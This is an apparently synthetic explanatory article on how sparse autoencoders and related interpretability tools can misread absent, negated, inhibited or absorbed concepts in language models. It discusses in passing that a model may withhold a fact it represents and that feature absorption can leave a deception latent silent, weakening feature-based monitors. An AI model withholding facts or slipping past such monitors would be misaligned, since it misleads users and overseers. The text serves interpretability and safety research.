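# How interpretability methods represent absence, negation and inhibited concepts in AI models

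## What kinds of absence can there be inside a model?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which properties of the input a trained neural network represents internally and how its parts turn those into an output. When researchers apply it to a large language model, they usually get a list of the features that were active at some point in the computation, each with a positive number for its strength.

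Such a list describes what is present in a model, but several of the things people most want to know concern what is absent. A model may comply with a dangerous request because the internal signal that normally leads to a refusal stayed low. A signal that usually accompanies honest answers may stay inactive during a false one. Or a model may represent the fact that a drug is unsafe in pregnancy but leave it out of its advice. The refusal and honesty signals may not appear on the list at all, while the pregnancy risk may well appear there even though the answer omits it.

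### Activations, features and dictionaries

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is often thousands long. A stack of layers then refines these vectors. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) calls the vector at one layer and one token position an activation. The residual stream is the running vector at one position as it passes from layer to layer.

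In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two parts, attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). An attention head reads information from the streams of earlier tokens and writes it into the stream of the current one. The MLP works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the incoming activation, passes the sum through a nonlinear function, and adds its own fixed vector, scaled by the result, to the stream.

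Heads and MLP layers both add their output to the residual stream, so at any depth the stream is the sum of everything that earlier components wrote (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, 2026). A vector can therefore be absent from the sum even though one component wrote it, because a later component wrote the same vector with the opposite sign. A researcher who looks only at the sum cannot tell this from a run in which neither component wrote anything.

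Most work in the field assumes that a feature, meaning a property the model represents, corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Suppose an activation had only two numbers in it, and suppose the model used the direction (0.6, 0.8) for "sea" and (0.8, −0.6) for "animal". Both directions have length 1 and they stand at right angles. The activation (3.4, 1.2) is then 3 times the sea direction, (1.8, 2.4), plus 2 times the animal direction, (1.6, −1.2). To recover the strengths, multiply the activation by each direction entry by entry and add up:

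- sea: 0.6 × 3.4 + 0.8 × 1.2 = 3
- animal: 0.8 × 3.4 − 0.6 × 1.2 = 2

A sentence about a harbour wall might instead give the activation (1.8, 2.4), which is 3 along the "sea" direction and 0 along the "animal" direction. Neither number in the vector is zero, so you can detect the absence of "animal" only if you already know which direction represents it.

Real models seem to represent far more features than their activations have numbers. The directions then cannot all be at right angles, so a reading along one picks up some of the others. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) calls this cross-talk and explains that models can tolerate it because few features are active at once, so most of the possible interference never happens. In the toy example, a third direction (1, 0) for "legal document" would give a reading of 3.4 on the sea-and-animal activation, even though that activation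 was built without the "legal document" feature.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to undo this mixing. An SAE is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation from just a few of them. According to Zhang and colleagues, the dictionary typically has 16 to 128 times as many directions as the activation has numbers. Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent. Many researchers also call latents "features", which blurs the difference between what the model represents and what the tool found. A few latents per activation is expected to be enough because, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, a body of text covers many concepts but a single sentence involves only some of them. To label a latent, researchers commonly give a language model some texts on which the latent is strong and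 some on which it is weak, and ask what the strong ones share. A transcoder works the same way, except that it imitates what an MLP layer computes from its input instead of rebuilding one activation.

### Five things that go by the name of absence

Most inactive latents are inactive because their concepts are irrelevant to the prompt, and this kind of absence needs no explanation. For example, a latent for whales will be inactive on a recipe for lentil soup. Swain and Dutta (2026) put the share of latents that are inactive on any given prompt at roughly 99% in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*.

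Negation is different, because the text mentions the concept to deny it. "A shark is not a mammal" contains the word "mammal", and the model has to represent mammals somehow to make sense of the sentence. The claim that sharks are mammals is missing. A latent may also respond to the denial itself. Peng and colleagues list one labeled "Phrases emphasizing negation or absence", from an SAE trained on speeches in the US Congress. Going by its label, that latent indicates that a speaker has denied something, but not what was denied.

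A latent can be inactive because the input does not drive it, or because other active latents inhibit it. Inhibition is an influence of one component that lowers another's activation, and it can keep a latent below the level at which it would register even when the input drives it. Swain and Dutta build their work on this distinction. They call the inhibited latent *suppressed* and argue that the usual tools cannot distinguish it from one the input does not drive.

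Inhibition can be a normal part of how a model works. The forum post *Entity Recognition Feature Steering in Gemma 2 2B* summarizes an example that Anthropic's researchers found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older model from the company. The model declines to answer by default, and features for known entities suppress that default. On this account, suppressing refusal is part of how the model answers an ordinary question about a famous person, though the same suppression would be alarming if the request were for help with a crime.

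Some neurons work like a car's seat-belt lamp, which lights up when the belt is *not* fastened. The presence of a concept lowers the neuron's activation, so its absence raises it. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) call this an encoded absence. Their examples include a motion detector in the fruit fly that responds to rightward movement only if there is no leftward movement, and an image classifier that is more confident of an Irish setter when the picture shows no sign of a spaniel. The absence produces a positive number, which someone reading the activations could easily mistake for the presence of something else.

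Encoded absence and inhibition can be the same mechanism observed in different states. Evidence of a spaniel inhibits the setter neuron; when there is no spaniel, the inhibition lifts and the neuron responds. A researcher would find inhibition when studying the neuron with a spaniel in view, and an encoded absence when studying it without one.

Finally, a model can omit a fact, meaning that it represents the fact but leaves it out of its answer, like a used-car seller who knows about an accident and doesn't mention it. To establish an omission, one has to show that the model had the fact in the first place. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando et al., 2024) offers some evidence on that step. It identifies directions in a model's activations that mark whether the model recognises the person or thing in a question. Pushing activations along those directions could make the model refuse questions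 about entities it recognised, or invent attributes for ones it did not.

Even without any such pressure, a model's behaviour can fail to reflect what it represents. The forum post *Abstention Geometry* describes a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters that represents whether a question has an answer separately from whether the model will abstain. This gap is milder than withholding a fact, but in both cases the activations contain information that does not determine the output.

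### Suppression in the sense of shrinkage

Much of the literature on SAEs uses "suppression" to mean that an SAE underestimates the strengths of its active latents, which has nothing to do with inhibition. *Fixing Feature Suppression in SAEs* (Wright and Sharkey, 2024) traces this effect to the training objective, which rewards accurate reconstruction but commonly adds a penalty proportional to the total of the latents' strengths (an L1 penalty) to keep the number of active latents small. The SAE can then lower its overall loss by underestimating every strength somewhat.

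Wright and Sharkey's simplest example has a single feature whose true strength is 1 when it occurs. If the SAE outputs a strength of *a*, the loss is (1 − *a*)² + *ca*, where *c* is the weight of the penalty. The loss is lowest at *a* = 1 − *c*/2, so with *c* = 0.2 the SAE outputs 0.9. It also subtracts 0.1 from weaker features, so a true strength of 0.5 becomes 0.4, and a true strength of 0.08 becomes zero. In Pythia-70m, a small open model, they found that rebuilt activations had on average less than 90% of their original length at every layer but the last.

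*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) calls the same effect shrinkage, which is a better name because the SAE underestimates the feature's strength while nothing in the model is holding it down. A different design, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* largest latents. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao et al., 2024) found that this removes the bias. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) confirmed this on a toy model by fixing which latents were active and refitting their strengths for the best reconstruction. The strengths from the penalized SAE rose by 22.5%, while those from the TopK SAE changed by 0.05%.

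In practice, the feature at 0.08 is the one that can mislead someone looking for absences. The list shows it as zero, the same value it shows for a feature that other components suppress and for whales in the soup recipe.

### Reading a state and changing it

Researchers have a handful of standard tools for looking inside a model. Two of them read activations without changing them. A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to pick out one property, such as whether a statement is true. A successful probe shows that the information is present but, as Zhao warns, not that the model uses it. The logit lens takes an activation from the middle of the model and applies the step that normally turns the last layer's output into scores for the next token, so researchers can read the activation as words. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the activation at "Tower" in a prompt about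 the Eiffel Tower gives "France" first and "Paris" third. They caution that information that later layers rely on may not appear among the top words.

The other tools intervene on the model. Ablation removes a component's contribution, by setting it to zero or to an average value, and measures how the output changes. It works well on active components. Setting a latent to zero when it is already zero changes nothing, so ablation on that prompt cannot show what the latent would have done if it had been active.

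Patching replaces an activation in one run with the matching activation from another. Lincroft and colleagues use a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, which the model completes with "Paris", and one about the Colosseum, which it completes with "Rome". They run the Colosseum prompt again with one activation copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts to "Paris", that activation contained enough information to change it. Otherwise, the relevant information was somewhere else.

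Steering adds a direction to the activations, or subtracts it, to see whether the model's behaviour changes. It can turn on something that was inactive. But it may also bypass whatever would normally have produced the signal, so a successful steering experiment shows what a direction can do, but not whether the model would ever have used it.

### Absent compared with what?

An activation contains no record of what might have been in it. About 99% of latents are inactive at any moment, so a list of absences would include almost the whole dictionary, and the few that matter would be hard to find. To identify a latent's absence as worth noticing, a researcher must have expected the latent to be active, and that expectation has to come from outside the activation.

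The standard for judging absence can come from another input. In patching, for example, the Eiffel Tower prompt is the standard for the Colosseum prompt. Similarly, Hesse and colleagues' definition of encoded absence compares a neuron's activation on the same input with and without the concept. Choosing the comparison can be difficult. Hesse and colleagues point to earlier work on images of handwritten digits that treated black pixels as absence. But in a photograph, black pixels can carry meaning, and then it is unclear whether the model is responding to a missing object or to the presence of black.

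The expectation can also come from another model, often an earlier version of the same one. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, trained small networks to compress 16 features into four numbers and rebuild them, and then trained the networks further to keep the output for one feature low. They also call this suppression, which is a third use of the word. Afterwards, that output was no better than chance at detecting the feature, ranking an input with the feature above an input without it about half the time.

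Samanta and colleagues had saved the earlier network, so they could restore a single number, the output's bias, to its old value. In networks set up so that the target feature shared an axis with another one, this raised the success rate from 0.505 to 0.815. The feature was still present, but a threshold had blocked it. When they let the compressing part of the network change at full speed during the quieting, the same repair left the rate at 0.501. Both outputs had gone equally quiet, so without the earlier network there would have been no old value to restore and little reason to suspect that the two cases differed.

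Identifying an omitted fact requires a norm about what a good answer contains, as well as a comparison with another input or model. A doctor may know a patient's shoe size, but leaving it out of a letter is not an omission because the letter doesn't need it. Whether the answer about the drug should have mentioned pregnancy likewise depends on a norm, which someone has to state before any tool can check the model's activations against it. Similarly, a weak refusal signal is a warning sign only on requests the model should have refused, and people disagree about which those are.

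## What does a zero mean when features can only be positive?

An SAE latent can be zero because its concept is irrelevant to the input, only weakly present, or inhibited. It can also be zero for several other reasons, some of which come from the SAE's design rather than from what the model is doing.

### How an SAE computes a strength

An SAE first computes a pre-activation for every latent, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation plus a constant, the bias. A fixed rule then turns each pre-activation into a strength. To rebuild the activation, the SAE multiplies each latent's dictionary direction by its strength and adds up the results. If *x* is the activation, the steps are:

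- pre-activations: *p* = *Ex* + *b*
- strengths: *f* = rule(*p*)
- rebuilt activation: *x̂* = *Df* + *b*′

Each latent has an encoder direction (a row of *E*), which detects a feature, and a dictionary direction (a column of *D*), which adds that feature to the reconstruction. The two directions need not match.

ReLU, the oldest of the common rules, keeps positive pre-activations unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used it to decompose a one-layer transformer. JumpReLU gives each latent its own positive threshold and replaces pre-activations below that threshold with zero. TopK ranks all the pre-activations for a token and keeps only the *k* largest.

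*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) explains why a threshold helps. A latent's pre-activation might be 2 when its feature is present and 0.3, because of cross-talk, when it is absent. ReLU lets the 0.3 through, so the feature looks faintly present. Lowering the bias by 0.5 removes this false reading but also reduces the true one to 1.5, whereas a threshold of 0.5 removes the 0.3 and leaves the 2 unchanged.

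Here is what the rules make of five latents on one token:

| Pre-activation | ReLU | JumpReLU, threshold 2 | TopK, *k* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The definition of TopK allows negative strengths. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports that the *k* largest values are almost always positive in practice, and the paper's code also applies a ReLU.

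TopK also makes a latent's zero depend on the other latents. The latent at 2.4 is set to zero only because another reached 6.0, and it would be active on a token without that stronger latent. For an SAE on GPT-4o, *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) replaced TopK after training with a JumpReLU that had one threshold for all latents, which made each latent's strength independent of the others. A newer rule, BatchTopK, selects the strongest latents across a whole batch of activations during training and switches to a fixed threshold afterwards, as *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes. So a zero in a trained BatchTopK SAE means the same as in a JumpReLU SAE.

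### Why strengths cannot be negative

The restriction to positive strengths is older than language models. *Non-negative sparse coding* (Hoyer, 2002) combined sparse coding, which describes each data point with a few active features that may add or subtract, with non-negative matrix factorisation, which only lets features add. Hoyer objected that subtraction lets features cancel each other out, which conflicts with the intuitive idea of building a whole from parts. Earlier researchers had applied non-negative matrix factorisation to photographs of faces and found lips, noses and eyes.

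SAEs use only part of this idea. Hoyer required the data, the features and the strengths all to be non-negative, so nothing could cancel. In an SAE only the strengths are non-negative, so the dictionary directions can point against each other and two active latents can still cancel in the rebuilt activation.

A one-sided latent is also easier to label. Bricken and colleagues wanted to describe when each feature is active. If strengths can only be positive, one description based on the texts where the latent is strongest is enough. A latent that could go negative would need a second description for its negative values, and someone would have to check that the two were opposites.

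Bricken and colleagues also chose their design because they worried that a more powerful method might recover features that the model itself could not read out. An SAE with a ReLU is about as powerful as one of the model's own MLP layers. The activations they decomposed were never negative, because they came from neurons with a ReLU. Later SAEs often work on the residual stream, where both positive and negative values are normal, so positivity is harder to assume. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, calls positivity "a common but non-essential choice".

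### The opposite end of a direction

Suppose a model represents the mood of a review along one direction *d* of length 1, with praise at the positive end and complaint at the negative end. A negative review gives the activation −0.8*d*. An SAE with a latent for *d* and no biases computes a pre-activation of −0.8. Latent strengths can't be negative, so the latent's strength is zero, and so is the reconstructed activation. Someone reading the list of active latents would conclude that the review has no mood.

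If the dictionary also has a latent for −*d*, that latent's pre-activation is +0.8, and 0.8 × (−*d*) restores the activation exactly. *AbsTopK* (2025) argues that positive-only SAEs always either split opposed concepts, such as positive and negative sentiment, between two latents or lose one side. Like *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), it proposes latents with signed strengths instead.

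Real SAEs do learn pairs of latents that point in opposite directions. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens, which many researchers had suspected of being junk. They scored each latent by looking for a partner that pointed the other way. The score multiplies the cosine similarity of the pair's encoder directions (1 for the same direction, −1 for opposite ones) by that of their dictionary directions, so a perfectly opposed pair gets −1 × −1 = 1. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The pattern held for JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, and for GPT-2 and Gemma models.

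To test whether these dense latents were an accident of training, Sun and colleagues removed the latents' directions from the activations of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned very few dense latents. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents did not have this effect. So the dense directions belong to the model, and the SAE splits each of them in two.

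For a pair like this, a zero on one latent often means that its partner is active, and subtracting one activation from the other recovers a signed value. It may still be hard to say what each latent represents. In one text, a pair from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B seemed to separate facts about a casino from a search for a buyer. In another, the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues steered the model towards one latent or the other and had a language model judge which latent's example texts each continuation resembled. The judge called 4% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text, and 71% when they came from elsewhere. A zero on one of these latents therefore has no fixed meaning outside the text where it occurs.

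Dorrell derives antipodal pairs from the training objective, using a model in which all the data lie along a single line. But the evidence from real SAEs concerns directions in use much of the time. If the negative end of a direction matters only on rare inputs, an SAE gains little from using a latent for it, and the grumpy review may well not show up in its latents.

### Weak inputs and cancelled inputs

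For example, two latents, A and B, might each have a JumpReLU threshold of 2. The residual stream is a sum, so you can calculate how much each earlier component contributes to a latent's pre-activation. One component contributes +5 to latent A and another contributes −3.5, while latent B receives only +0.1. With the biases at zero, the pre-activations are 1.5 and 0.1. Both are below the threshold, so both latents have a strength of zero.

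The pre-activations show that A came fairly close to its threshold and B did not, a difference that the strengths don't show. But a third latent that received a single contribution of +1.5 would have the same pre-activation as A. To find out that something held A down, you have to split its pre-activation into separate contributions, and the SAE's output includes neither the pre-activation nor the contributions.

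The meaning of a zero also depends on how the threshold is set. Rajamanoharan and colleagues train their SAEs with a fixed penalty for every active latent. Raising a latent's threshold slightly avoids the penalty on some tokens but makes their reconstruction worse, and training pushes the threshold towards the point where these two effects balance. A pre-activation just below the threshold means that including the latent would have improved the reconstruction by less than the penalty, so the feature could easily be present. With a higher penalty, the same model reading the same text would produce more zeros.

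Researchers sometimes bypass the threshold for this reason. When Sun and colleagues looked for latents that track a token's position in a sentence, they measured how far each activation extended along the latent's direction, because they expected that direction to encode position even below the threshold. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* also ran its probes on the pre-activations when it tested whether latents had captured 61 known distinctions.

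In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) used pre-activations to investigate why latents go to zero. They built 200 sequences, each starting with a sentence such as "This is a shovel" and adding up to five adjectives before the noun. If latents stood for separate concepts, adding "yellow" should leave the shovel latents active and activate some for yellow. SAEs trained on artificial activations with known features mostly behaved this way.

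In real language models, though, typically between 20% and 60% of the latents that were active on the bare noun were inactive on the same noun once it had adjectives. The losses grew with each adjective, but more slowly after the second. Bolik and colleagues found much the same across models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. (They point out that a TopK SAE could never pass this test, since each new latent has to push out an old one.)

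Bolik and colleagues next examined the lost latents, with the most detailed results from Gemma 3 270M. They ran the same SAE on the model's earlier layers and found that, in the middle of the network, roughly 60% of the lost latents had been active in an earlier layer. For these latents, they checked the pre-activation at the noun in the layer where the latent had gone missing. They called it near zero if it lay within one threshold of zero on either side, and negative if it was lower than that. Around 80% were near zero and only a few were negative. They interpret this as removal of the latents rather than suppression by something negative.

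The numbers do not fully support that interpretation. Latent A would count as near zero because 1.5 lies between −2 and 2, even though the −3.5 is the only reason it is inactive. The result is evidence against inhibition strong enough to push pre-activations far below zero, but not against inhibition that only cancels most of the drive. The lost latents that had never been active earlier are even harder to classify, since most were neither consistently near zero nor consistently negative.

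### Absorption: present, but credited to another latent

A latent can also be inactive when the concept on its label is clearly present in the input. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found this in *A is for Absorption*, using a task with unambiguous answers: naming the first letter of a word. They trained probes to read the first letter from Gemma 2 2B's activations and looked for the SAE latents that best matched the probes. One latent seemed to stand for "starts with S" and was active on nearly every S-word they tested, but not on "short".

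On "short", a different latent that responds to variants of that word was active. Its dictionary direction contained about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main latent's did, but the latent activated about five times as strongly, which made up the difference. Ablating it badly damaged the model's ability to name the letter. The effect disappeared when Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" part from the latent before ablating it, showing that the word-specific latent had absorbed the general concept.

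The sparsity penalty explains why a latent for "starts with S" can be zero on "short". Let "starts with S" be the direction (1, 0) and "short" the direction (0, 1), so that the token "short" gives the activation (1, 1). An SAE could reconstruct it with one latent for each direction, both at strength 1, for a total of 2. It could also use a single latent along (0.71, 0.71) at strength 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second has a lower total strength and fewer active latents, so a penalty on either favors it. The "starts with S" latent must then stay at zero on "short" while still responding to "sand", which is (1, 0). An encoder direction of (1, −1) achieves this, since it gives 1 on "sand" and 1 − 1 = 0 on "short".

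That last sum splits into contributions of +1 and −1, much like latent A's +5 and −3.5, but the −1 comes from the encoder the SAE learned. It could easily be mistaken for inhibition, though nothing in the model is suppressing "starts with S", and the model can still spell the word. Pre-activations help separate different kinds of zero, but they describe the model only through the SAE's encoder.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably underestimates the problem, because it counts a case only if the main latent is completely inactive and one other latent clearly dominates. They also warn against relying on single latents to detect deceptive behaviour. If an SAE had a general latent for deception and a narrower one for forged invoices, the general latent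 could be zero on those invoices.

Splitting is similar to absorption but milder. One of the SAEs had separate latents for lowercase and uppercase L, so the lowercase latent is zero on "Louise". This zero is harmless as long as you know about the uppercase latent.

Later work suggests that better training will not eliminate absorption. Dorrell proves that a dictionary optimal for the usual objective never contains a feature that is active only when another is. "Short" cannot occur without "starts with S", so even an optimal dictionary would not have a latent for each. Matryoshka SAEs, introduced in 2025, change the objective. They train a series of nested dictionaries. The smallest has to rebuild the activation with only a few latents, which makes general concepts more likely to keep their own latents.

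Bolik and colleagues included Matryoshka SAEs in their adjective experiment and found broadly the same losses as with the other designs. They conclude from this that absorption alone does not explain why the shovel latents vanish. They doubt that cross-talk does either, so the cause of most of these zeros remains unknown.

### Concepts that never reach the list

Some concepts have no latent, so the list does not contain even a zero for them, and whatever they contributed to the activation ends up in the reconstruction error. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* measured the effect of this error by replacing an activation inside GPT-4 with the version rebuilt by an SAE with 16 million latents. The resulting model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same SAE scored 98.2% on a more common and more flattering measure, which compares the damage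 with that of deleting the activation.

Those figures are for a 2024 SAE on a model that is now old, and they don't show which concepts went missing. Some of the error may be unstructured noise, but some may be important. Rare concepts are likely to be part of it, because leaving one out raises the SAE's average loss only slightly. Dorrell adds that real SAEs satisfy the conditions for an optimal dictionary on data like their training data, and violate them more and more as the test data become less similar. A dictionary therefore fits worst on unusual prompts, which may be the ones a safety researcher cares about most.

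A dictionary can also contain latents that never activate. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* counts a latent as dead if it has been inactive for 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents died during training. In the largest SAE, 7% were dead, which is more than a million latents whose zeros give no information about the input.

Which concepts an SAE misses also depends on its design. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) argues that every SAE design assumes something about how models encode concepts, and that these assumptions determine which concepts the SAE can find. Some concepts take up several dimensions rather than a single direction, and some cannot be separated from the rest by a straight boundary. SAEs that didn't account for these properties failed to recover such concepts, while a new design that did account for them found some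 that the others had missed.

A zero in one SAE is weak evidence that a concept is absent, so it makes sense to check it with an SAE of another design. That check can still miss the negative end of a direction, because ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs all lose it unless it has its own latent.

### Concepts that seem to be missing from one model

Crosscoders can make a concept look absent from an entire model. A crosscoder is an SAE variant that rebuilds the activations of two models at once, often the same model before and after further training. Each latent has one dictionary direction per model. If the direction for one model shrinks to length zero, researchers take the concept to exist only in the other model.

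In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025), Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They found that many of the latents that appeared unique to the chat model stood for concepts the base model also had.

One cause is shrinkage. If a concept is strong in the chat model and faint in the base model, the penalty can reduce the faint contribution to zero, so the concept appears to have been created by chat training. The crosscoder may also reconstruct the base model's version of a concept from other latents, which makes the chat latent look exclusive to the chat model even though both models share the concept.

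To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues developed a test that measures how much of the base model's activations a supposedly chat-only direction can explain. They also trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which has no such penalty, and found far fewer false absences.

### Absences with a direction of their own

A positive-only method can still show an absence if the model gives that absence its own direction. For example, the grumpy review appears on the list once the dictionary has a latent for −*d*. The latent for "Phrases emphasizing negation or absence" in the congressional speeches is another example. In both cases, the model adds a signal to the activation that the SAE has to reconstruct. If a model marks dangerous requests with a strong signal and harmless ones with no signal, the SAE can learn a latent for danger but has nothing from which to learn one for harmlessness.

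Even when an absence has its own latent, the label may fail to show it. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* describes a feature from earlier work by Bills and colleagues that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that predicted activity on every "stop" got a high score, because the scoring method mostly rewarded predicting activity where the feature was active and hardly penalized predicting it where there was none. Someone who relied on that label would see the feature activate on "don't stop" and conclude that the model was representing stopping.

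## Do signed decompositions detect more?

A positive-only SAE loses the negative end of a direction unless it learns a second latent for it. A signed decomposition can represent both ends with one latent, because the latent's strength can be negative. Two research teams have built signed SAEs, and their experiments support this claim much better than the further claim that a negative strength is evidence of a concept's absence.

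### Where the ban on negative strengths comes from

*AbsTopK* derives the common SAEs from an older problem called sparse coding. Given a dictionary *D* and an activation *x*, the task is to find strengths *f* that rebuild *x* well while most latents stay inactive. The best strengths minimise

½‖*x* − (*Df* + *b*′)‖² + λ*R*(*f*)

The first term is half the squared reconstruction error. *R* is a penalty on strengths that are not sparse, and λ is its weight.

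The proximal gradient method solves this problem by repeating two moves. The first changes *f* in the direction that reduces the reconstruction error fastest. The second adjusts the result to lower the penalty without straying far from where the first move ended. An SAE amounts to a single round of this, starting with every strength at zero and using a step size of 1:

1. The first move gives *p* = *D*ᵀ(*x* − *b*′). This subtracts a constant vector from the activation and takes a reading along each dictionary direction, as in the sea-and-animal example.
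2. The second move replaces *p* with the *f* that minimises ½‖*f* − *p*‖² + λ*R*(*f*).
3. To make up for stopping after one round, training may choose any matrix *E* in place of *D*ᵀ and any bias *b* in place of −*D*ᵀ*b*′. The pre-activations become *p* = *Ex* + *b*, as in an ordinary SAE encoder, and the second move becomes the rule that turns them into strengths.

Each choice of *R* produces a different rule. For JumpReLU, *R* counts the active latents. If λ is 2 and a latent has a pre-activation of 3, keeping it at 3 adds a penalty of 2 to the objective, while setting it to zero adds ½ × 3² = 4.5, so the latent stays active. The two amounts are equal at a pre-activation of √(2λ) = 2, which is therefore the threshold.

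A pre-activation of −3 gives the same two losses, so a penalty on the number of active latents would keep it too. JumpReLU sets it to zero only because *R* has a second term, which is infinite if any strength is negative and zero otherwise. The penalties that produce ReLU and TopK contain the same term. The rest of *R* is the sum of the strengths for ReLU and a limit of *k* active latents for TopK.

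Without that term, TopK becomes AbsTopK, which keeps the *k* pre-activations furthest from zero, with their signs. If the pre-activations are 3.0, −2.5, 0.4 and −0.1 and *k* is 2, TopK keeps 3.0 and 0.4, while AbsTopK keeps 3.0 and −2.5. So sparsity alone does not require positive strengths. The derivation cannot show whether language models use both ends of their directions, which has to be tested empirically.

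### AbsTopK on seven tasks

*AbsTopK* compared the new rule with TopK and JumpReLU on GPT-2 Small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B, at two layers of each. AbsTopK rebuilt activations more accurately at most sparsity levels. Six of the seven tasks came from SAEBench, the standard test suite for SAEs:

- Sparse probing measures whether a few latents are enough to recognise a property such as a text's language.
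- RAVEL measures whether changing some latents can alter one fact about a city or a person and leave the others alone.
- The absorption task is based on Chanin and colleagues' first-letter test.
- The unlearning task measures how well negative clamping of latents removes dangerous biological knowledge.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts from a classifier that confuses profession with gender, and measures how far ablating the gender latents repairs it.
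- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) measures whether ablating the latents for one class damages the probe for that class and spares the rest.

AbsTopK had the best score in 40 of 48 comparisons, which covered eight model layers and six tasks, and tied in one. On layer 18 of Qwen3-4B, for example, it scored 0.35 on SCR, compared with 0.28 for JumpReLU and 0.26 for TopK. On sparse probing at the same layer, it scored 0.83 and TopK scored 0.82.

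AbsTopK won at all eight layers only on SCR and TPP, which are the two least trustworthy tasks. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited SAEBench and concluded that nobody should use either task to evaluate SAEs. When the tests ablated 500 latents, both scores fell as an SAE trained for longer. On artificial data with known features, SCR scores at large numbers of ablated latents fell as the SAEs' true quality rose.

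Excluding SCR and TPP, AbsTopK won 24 of 32 comparisons and lost seven. The best support for AbsTopK comes from RAVEL, where it won six of eight comparisons by 0.01 to 0.04. Chanin found that a gap of 0.004 on RAVEL is meaningful, because rerunning the benchmark on the same SAE barely changed the score. That threshold accounts for noise from the benchmark but not from retraining the SAE with a different random seed. The corresponding threshold for sparse probing with a single latent was 0.035, and only one of AbsTopK's six wins on sparse probing exceeded it.

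In the seventh task, *AbsTopK* steered models towards safer behaviour, either by clamping one latent to a constant or by adding a difference-in-means direction. HarmBench measured how safely the models handled harmful requests, and MMLU, a broad exam, measured how much general ability they kept. Higher scores are better on both.

| Model and layer | Test | Unsteered | TopK | AbsTopK | Difference-in-means |
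|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 18 | HarmBench | 17.0 | 78.2 | 81.3 | 80.6 |
| | MMLU | 77.3 | 75.2 | 75.9 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, 20 | HarmBench | 17.0 | 77.0 | 79.0 | 80.0 |
| | MMLU | 77.3 | 75.0 | 76.4 | 76.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 | HarmBench | 19.0 | 69.8 | 70.2 | 70.8 |
| | MMLU | 52.2 | 49.1 | 51.3 | 51.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 16 | HarmBench | 19.0 | 70.2 | 71.7 | 72.0 |
| | MMLU | 52.2 | 48.5 | 51.0 | 50.8 |

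AbsTopK and difference-in-means perform about equally well. Difference-in-means was safer in three of the four settings, and AbsTopK kept slightly more general ability in three. The gap between AbsTopK and TopK is clearer on Gemma, where steering with TopK lowered MMLU scores by about three points or more and steering with AbsTopK lowered them by about one. Nearly matching difference-in-means is a respectable result for a method that learns its dictionary without labels, since earlier work had found difference-in-means better than SAEs at steering. But these experiments test control, and a latent can be useful for making a model refuse even if its negative values are useless as a sign that something is missing.

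### A dead zone with two sides

The Sign-Aware Gated SAE, from a team at Amazon Web Services, puts a threshold on each side of zero. It builds on the Gated SAE, which separates the decision whether a latent is active from the estimate of how strong it is. For each latent, *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* first computes a reading *t* = *d* · (*x* − *b*′), where *d* is the latent's dictionary direction. A gate value, which is a rescaled and shifted copy of *t*, then decides the sign:

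- above an upper threshold, the latent is positive;
- below a lower threshold, it is negative;
- in the dead zone between the two, it is zero.

A separate scale and offset convert *t* into the strength. If the thresholds are 2 and −2 and the scaling leaves *t* unchanged, readings of 5, −3 and −1.5 become strengths of 5, −3 and 0. The thresholds are not subtracted from the nonzero strengths, so the penalty does not shrink them. The same dictionary direction is added for a positive strength and subtracted for a negative one.

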